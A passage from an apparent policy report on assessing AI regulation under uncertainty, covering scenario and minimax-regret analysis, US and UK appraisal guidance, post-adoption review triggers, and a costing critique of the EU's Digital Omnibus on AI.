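0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.6

over ten years, or 2.88 over the remaining eight. The table adds the expected value of the first two years. Its last column assumes that all the benefits in the extreme case depend on what the government does in those two years, for instance because nobody can retrieve a dangerous system after its release.

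| First two years, then the best option | Benefits spread evenly | Extreme-case benefits all early |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Reporting duty | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Licensing | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Licensing that nobody can reverse | −0.3 | −0.3 |

If benefits arrive evenly, the starting option matters little as long as the government can change it later. The large loss comes from a licensing system that the government can't undo, for example because developers have moved abroad or closed. If instead the harm can't be undone, waiting without a rule leads to large losses, and a licence that expires after two years is the best way to start.

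The calculation also assumes that two years are enough to learn which scenario is under way. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues hardly differ before the end of 2027, so a government that waited until then might learn little. If it learned nothing, it would only lose a fifth of the benefit of reporting. A reporting duty may speed up learning by giving officials information about incidents that they would otherwise not see. Reviews and triggers for changing a rule work only if someone collects that information.

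### What governments ask of their analysts

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis. The 2003 version let them present scenarios without probabilities when the uncertainty is too great to quantify. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), written by a legal scholar, called the guidance vague and proposed new wording. Under the proposal, agencies would say when they can't quantify a probability, include catastrophic outcomes that have credible scientific support, and explain how they chose their scenarios. They would also consider formal methods, including robust decision making and α-maxmin, which gives a weight of α to an option's worst outcome and 1 − α to its best.

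OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) kept the 2003 version's passage on scenarios. It recommends testing results with alternative models and finding "switch points", the values at which an option's net benefit changes sign or another option becomes best. It suggests real options analysis where harm or investment is hard to reverse, and notes that delay can be especially costly when a rule guards against irreversible harm. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, it asks for a probability distribution of the results "when feasible and appropriate". The 2003 version asked for one without that qualification.

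In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directing OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, thinks a revision was justified, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

The change can affect the choice of a rule through the discount rate, which analysts use to convert future amounts into today's values. The 2023 version set a main rate of 2 percent, while the 2003 version uses 3 and 7 percent. Suppose the extreme-case benefits in the example arrive in 20 years and all other amounts arise now. At 2 percent, licensing's $30 billion is worth $20 billion today and reporting's $10 billion is worth $7 billion, so licensing is still the minimax regret choice. At 7 percent, they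 are worth $7.8 billion and $2.6 billion. Reporting's largest regret is then $5.2 billion, less than licensing's $6 billion, so reporting becomes the minimax regret choice.

The same order makes a single cost figure more important. Agencies must identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and give a "best approximation" of each new regulation's total costs or savings. These figures count towards a yearly limit on each agency's additional costs, but benefits don't. An agency can still publish a range in its assessment, but it must choose one number from it for the limit.

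The UK government asks for a central estimate and a range. For the preferred option, it requires at least a sensitivity analysis and switching values (break-even points). For more uncertain proposals, it describes scenario analysis, decision trees and real options analysis. It warns that real options analysis usually needs probabilities, which can introduce "spurious accuracy". The numbers in the table on waiting are open to this criticism, though the ranking of reversible and irreversible licences would stay the same under quite large changes in the probabilities.

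The *Green Book* also tells analysts not to compare options by their effect on GDP, because most proposals are too small to have a noticeable effect and analysts can't estimate the differences credibly. That fits the poor record of trade models in predicting which industries gain. The advice may be wrong for a rule that affects how fast a whole economy adopts AI, since the lost growth could be the largest cost.

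Its guidance on climate change would be a useful model for AI. It requires analysts to test proposals that run to 2040 or later against at least two scenarios, 2°C and 4°C of warming. A similar requirement for AI could prescribe a modest and an extreme scenario, so that departments no longer choose their own. The requirement would need to cover short horizons too, because most regulations have a ten-year horizon and the published AI scenarios already differ widely by 2030.

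According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026*, the new edition stresses that no single headline figure determines value for money. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, in *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, welcomes the move towards broader evidence for projects that could transform an economy, but says practical and consistent methods for including uncertainty are still hard to develop.

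### Does the choice of scenarios decide the answer?

Critics can reasonably say that scenario methods only move the judgement to where fewer people notice it. In the example, reporting becomes the minimax regret choice if the analyst removes the extreme scenario or adds the version in which licensing causes delays. An analyst who wants licensing can leave that version out. And no criterion can deal with an outcome that nobody has listed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* describes decision theory as the study of "known unknowns" rather than "unknown unknowns".

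Critics are right that judgement remains, and the best response is to disclose it. In its 2023 guidance, OMB notes that an analysis can imply a probability distribution even when nobody knows the true one, and asks agencies to state any such assumption. An agency can also publish the scenarios it rejected, with its reasons, and let outsiders propose others before it calculates the results.

Minimax regret also ignores how unlikely extreme cases are. In the first table, it leads to licensing even if the chance of extreme change is 1 percent. If modest change is still twice as likely as substantial change, licensing then has an expected loss of $3.3 billion. OMB's 2023 guidance calls worst-case analysis "of limited use" because it leaves out how likely each outcome is. This is a strong objection to relying on minimax regret alone. Officials could drop scenarios below some minimum probability,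 but that also requires probabilities, and a small change in the minimum could reverse the decision. It is better to publish expected values for several sets of probabilities next to the regrets. If both favor the same option, the choice is fairly safe. If they conflict, as in the example, officials have to decide how much they would pay for protection against an outcome they consider unlikely.

Neither objection is a reason to return to a single forecast, which amounts to giving one scenario a probability of 100 percent. An official who used only the most likely scenario in the example, modest change, would adopt no rule. That would give up an expected $1 billion at the original probabilities and up to $30 billion if change turned out extreme, and the assessment would show neither amount. Similarly, a second, slower forecast of cybercrime would have shown Californian legislators how much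 of the estimated benefit depended on one growth rate.

A table of scenarios also makes disagreements more specific. A developer who expects licensing to hold back useful products and a campaigner who fears a serious accident may accept every figure in the first table except the 30. They can look for evidence on that figure, such as how long regulators of medicines or aircraft take to approve new products and how many dangerous ones they stop.

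## Revising the assessment after the rule takes effect

Only experience can settle some disagreements between scenarios. Once licensing begins, for example, officials can see how long approvals take and how many dangerous systems it stops. To use what they learn, they need testable predictions, data collected from the first day onward, a date or threshold that triggers a new estimate, and the power to change the rule.

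### How often governments look back

Most governments have no system for revising an assessment after the rule takes effect. The OECD's *Ex post evaluation* covers 38 mostly rich countries in 2024. Seven required periodic evaluation of all primary laws, four of all major laws, and 13 of some laws, while 14 had no requirement. The average score for evaluating primary laws was 1.34 out of 4, up from 0.89 in 2014, and countries scored lowest on oversight and quality control. The OECD warns that governments without a system may pick laws to evaluate for political reasons, or wait until a rule has failed.

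In the United States, the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review, within ten years of issuing them, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. Several presidents have ordered broader reviews. Agencies mostly use these reviews to find rules to repeal or simplify, and seldom compare their forecasts with what firms later spent. The Office of Management and Budget's 2005 comparison of forecasts and outcomes covered only 47 rules from two decades.

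Collecting data is another obstacle. A US agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more firms needs OMB's approval, which usually takes months. The agency can avoid a later delay by requesting approval for the survey together with the rule.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials should evaluate a law before proposing to change it. The AI Act also has a review clause, which Springlex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review* reproduces as adopted in 2024. Every year, the Commission must check whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether to add new areas to the high-risk list.

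### Predictions that somebody can check

California's assessment depends partly on quantities that the state will be able to observe, although nobody can directly check its figure of 98,000 jobs. Firms that need a cybersecurity audit must certify to the privacy agency each year that they completed one. The largest firms start in April 2028 and the smallest in 2030, so by then the agency can compare the number of certificates with the number it estimated. If it receives half as many as it expected, either the estimate was too high or many firms are ignoring the rule, and inspecting a random sample of firms would show which.

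A prediction is easiest to check if it has a date, a data source and a range. In the made-up economy, analysts could predict that the median firm will log 300 to 500 review hours in the second year, based on records from a random sample of firms. If they are 80 percent confident in each of ten such ranges, about two outcomes should fall outside their ranges. If the ranges were sound and the errors independent, six or more would fall outside less than 1 percent of the time, so that result would mean the analysts had been overconfident.

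The sample can be small. Even if the standard deviation of compliance hours equals the average, records from 100 firms give the average to within about 20 percent, 19 times out of 20. Timing matters more than sample size, because a firm asked in 2031 how many hours it spent in 2028 will guess, and it may no longer be able to separate the rule's cost from the cost of other work. EPA's economists had both problems when they looked back at rules for paper mills and locomotives. Evaluators also need figures from before the rule, ideally for firms just above and just below its threshold.

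### Signs that the baseline has failed

Officials can watch several published quantities for signs that AI is changing faster than the baseline assumed.

| Quantity | Source | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given capability | Epoch AI's benchmark costs; Zhu's price index | Falling 13-fold a year (Epoch AI) or 40 percent a year (Zhu) |
| Developers under the EU's stricter duties | Notifications to the European Commission; Nagrath's count | 12 |
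| Share of firms using AI | Eurostat's yearly survey; US Census Bureau's surveys of firms | 13.5 percent of EU firms with ten or more staff in 2024 |
| Firms' spending on AI | Revenue that AI and cloud companies report | To record when the rule is adopted |
| Labour's share of income | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, every quarter | 60 percent in Korinek and colleagues' path without AI |

Prices give the earliest warning, but spending shows how firms respond. If the price of AI falls and firms spend a larger share of their costs on it, the elasticity of substitution is probably above 1, and a model that uses 0.5 needs a new value. Analysts should check that the increase isn't due to new kinds of AI products, which would call for a new weight as well.

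Labour's share of income will be among the last indicators to change. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, it falls by only about four percentage points by 2030, mostly after 2027. The US share fell by several points in the 2000s, long before generative AI, so a fall of that size would not be enough to identify AI as the cause.

The trigger for revising the assessment should be the value at which its conclusion changes. In the made-up economy, the rule's estimated net loss of 4,600 jobs halves if AI cuts the online service's staff from 40,000 to about 25,000, and disappears if it cuts them to about 11,000. The government could commit to making a new estimate if employment in the service falls below 25,000.

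Triggers can also go off by accident. Suppose officials watch five indicators, and ordinary fluctuations push each one past its threshold in 5 percent of years. If the indicators move independently, at least one false alarm occurs in

1 − 0.95^5 = 23 percent of years

Requiring two indicators to cross in the same year cuts this to about 2 percent. The actual rate would be higher, because a boom in technology spending can move several indicators at once. Waiting for the second indicator also delays the response to a real break.

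### Sunset clauses, sandboxes and the power to change a rule

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the government renews it. The deadline gives officials a strong reason to produce a new estimate, but a good rule can expire because nobody had time to review it. In January 2021, the US health department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it assessed them on time, generally every ten years. Under a new administration, the department withdrew the rule in 2022 before it took effect, concluding that the reviews would take far more work than it had estimated.

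A regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, can supply data before a rule applies to everyone. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed an EU-wide sandbox that the AI Office would run from 2028. Regulators could ask participants to log their hours, then compare the results with the official cost per system. The participants would be volunteers with free access to the regulator's advice, so their costs would probably be lower than an average firm's.

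New evidence is of little use unless someone can change the rule in response. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for general-purpose models without a new law, although the Parliament and the Council can object. Changing the duties or their starting dates requires legislation.

### Revising the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is a prominent example of an estimate that the US government revised repeatedly. It is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and agencies used it to value cuts in emissions. In 2010, a group of agencies published estimates and set a goal of revisiting them within two years or when much-improved models became available. The table shows the main estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020, in approximately 2020 prices.

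| Year of estimate | Administration | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | 32 |
| 2013 | Obama | 52 |
| 2016 | Obama | 51 |
| 2017 | Trump | 1–7 |
| 2021 | Biden | 51 |
| 2023 | Biden (EPA) | 190 |
| 2025 | Trump | None |

Much as the group had intended, the 2013 revision used newer versions of the same three climate-economy models and kept the discount rates and growth scenarios unchanged, so it was clear that the models had caused the increase. In 2017, the US National Academies recommended an update about every five years, with public comment and independent scientific review.

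The later changes followed elections. The first Trump administration disbanded the group, counted only harm within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration restored the earlier figure in 2021, and EPA replaced it in 2023. In 2025, the second Trump administration disbanded the group again and told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it.

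New evidence accounts for part of the increase from $51 to $190. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent, the 2021 estimate was $76 and the 2023 estimate was $120, so the new models and data raised it by about 60 percent. The rest of the increase came from lowering the main discount rate from 3 to 2 percent. An AI assessment could include the same breakdown at each revision, showing how much of the change came from new data and how much from choices such as the discount rate or whose losses to count. A new government could still make different choices, but voters could see which ones it had made.

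### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU revised its AI Act before most of it applied. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but standards bodies had missed a deadline for the technical standards that show firms how to comply, and many member states had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, as part of a package that it said could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

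*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, shows that the final law differs from the proposal in several ways.

| | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | When standards or other support are available, with a final deadline | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it, and firms lose their general duty | Firms must still take measures to support it |
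| Sexual deepfakes | No new ban | Ban on AI that makes them of identifiable people without consent |

The European Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year, and its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) contains the calculations.

| Measure | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ending firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
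| Delaying the high-risk rules | 34 percent of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Moving some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Ending some registrations | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |

The duty concerning staff accounts for between half and three quarters of the total. The Commission surveyed 44 companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. The percentages it reports are consistent with 36 companies answering the question on this cost, of which 13 put it at up to €10,000 a year and 10 put it higher. The Commission settled on an average of up to €1,000, reasoning that the survey overrepresented large companies and that firms train their staff anyway. These are sound reasons for choosing a lower figure, but no data support €1,000 in particular. If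 the average were €300, the saving would be €67 million, and if it were €3,000, the saving would be €668 million.

The final law kept this duty in a weaker form. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, firms must still adopt measures, but the law requires no specific level of knowledge. Firms may still save some money, since 54 percent of those that answered said uncertainty about the requirement had added to their costs. But the Commission calculated the €222.75 million saving assuming firms would no longer face the duty at all.

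The same estimate depends on how many firms use AI. The Commission used Eurostat's 2024 adoption rate of 13.5 percent and calculated that the saving could reach €1.24 billion if adoption rose to the EU's 2030 target of 75 percent. Eurostat's next survey put adoption at 20 percent in 2025, which raises the estimate, the largest item, by almost half to €330 million.

The 34 percent in the second row is the extra cost of complying without standards. Among the firms surveyed, 20 percent expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13.33 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 26.67 percent a rise of 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. The Commission doesn't show how it averaged these answers, but this calculation reproduces its result:

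0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 = 34 percent

The Commission may have treated every firm that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those firms out would give 57 percent, and a saving of €113 million to €340 million. The percentages fit either 15 or 30 answers, so only 9 or 18 firms supplied figures for this item.

The Commission then applied the 34 percent to the costs in its 2021 assessment, which relied on a guess about the share of high-risk systems. It lists the result as a recurring yearly saving, although the delay lasts 16 months for listed uses and a year for products. Firms also avoid the extra cost only if the standards are ready by the new dates. The Commission acknowledged that the change would also delay protection of people's rights, but did not put a value on that delay.

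Very little of this is evidence from the Act in operation. When the Commission made its proposal, only the bans, the duty concerning staff and the rules for general-purpose models applied. The Commission acknowledged that it had "no reliable calculations for compliance costs". It had better evidence that firms weren't ready. In a public consultation, the most common obstacle, named by 62 AI developers, was the lack of standards, guidance or other compliance tools. That supports a delay, but it doesn't show how much a delay saves.

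The Commission did no formal impact assessment because, it said, there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". But an assessment could have compared two ways of setting the start date. The Commission proposed a date that depended on when standards were ready, and legislators replaced it with fixed dates. Under the proposal, the rules could have started before the final deadline if standards were ready early, while fixed dates are easier for firms to plan around.

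The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised how the Commission prepared three urgent proposals on corporate sustainability, farm policy and migrant smuggling (*Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*). The complainants had objected to the lack of impact assessments. The inquiries did not cover the AI proposal.

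Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the AI Act more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only bought time. White & Case also concludes that the extension doesn't materially reduce the work. The Commission could still use the time to collect the data it lacked, for example by asking a random sample of developers to log their hours from now until the rules start. The OECD's *Way forward towards efficient and effective regulatory simplification* recommends that governments publish the actual outcomes of such simplifications.

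The delay leaves little evidence for the Act's first full evaluation, which the Commission plans for 2029. By then, the rules for products will have applied for about a year at most. The report on the high-risk list is due in August 2028, the month those rules begin.

### What American measures would tell assessors

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four commitments. The companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month.

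The accord creates no legal requirements, and the reports go to the companies' own boards. Audit fees and the number of staff on these teams would be the first actual figures for what such controls cost a leading developer, but the companies don't have to publish them. The accord also changes the baseline for any later law. An assessment of that law should exclude the cost of audits the companies would keep paying for without it, but count the full cost if they would stop, so assessors will have to judge how long a voluntary promise lasts.

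Outsiders know less about how the government itself reviews models. On 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, assessors can't tell which models the government reviews or what the review requires of developers.

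*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. That would produce counts of covered developers and of the regulator's objections, including the dangerous systems that licensing stops. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside companies, where they could observe compliance work, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

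A less prominent bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025, would be more useful for estimating effects on jobs. It would require large companies to report every quarter how many jobs they had cut, left unfilled or created because of AI. The reports would need checking against payroll data, because a company may prefer to blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway.

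California's law for developers of the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026. Each year from 2027, a state office must publish an anonymised summary of reported safety incidents, and the state's technology department must advise on whether to change the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. That comes close to a yearly revision of the coverage estimate, although legislators would still have to act on the advice.

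### What revision costs

Firms invest less in complying with a rule that may change. Suppose a company must spend €300,000 on a quality management system, and there is a one-in-three chance that the next review will drop the requirement. By waiting for the review, it saves an expected €100,000. If many companies wait, evaluators will find that few have complied, and the industry can cite this as a reason for another delay. Consumer groups and some standards bodies similarly warned the Commission about the Omnibus, saying that slowing down could discourage companies from investing in compliance. A government can reduce the problem by promising to treat firms that met the old version as compliant for several years after a change.

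Repeated expiry dates have the same effect on incentives. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. When companies doubted that the credit would continue, they had less reason to start long projects, the problem Robert Lucas described for investment credits.

Each review also gives organised groups another chance to change the rule. The final Omnibus moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, a change DIGITALEUROPE had asked for and the Commission had not proposed. Lobbying may not have been the reason, since machinery already has its own safety law. Interested parties can also improve an estimate. A business lobby paid for the review that found the arithmetical error in California's cybercrime forecast. Officials can use such criticism without reopening the whole rule if they publish their data and formulas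 and answer objections to the numbers separately from requests to change the duties.

The opposite danger is that a rule stays fixed while the economy changes around it. If the price of AI falls by 40 percent a year, it will drop by 87 percent in the four years between two EU reports. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned in an open letter of July 2026 of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution "but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Even the fast-tracked Omnibus, which mainly changed dates, took eight months from proposal to law.

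Governments can limit both dangers by revising different parts of the assessment on different schedules. Updating prices, adoption rates and the number of covered firms every year takes little work and leaves everyone's duties unchanged. A full new estimate is worth doing when a trigger is met or a fixed date arrives. Changing the duties is worthwhile only if that estimate would alter the choice of rule. In the made-up economy, a fall in the service's staff to 25,000 would require new job figures but might leave the review duty unchanged, because its main purpose is to catch wrong decisions.
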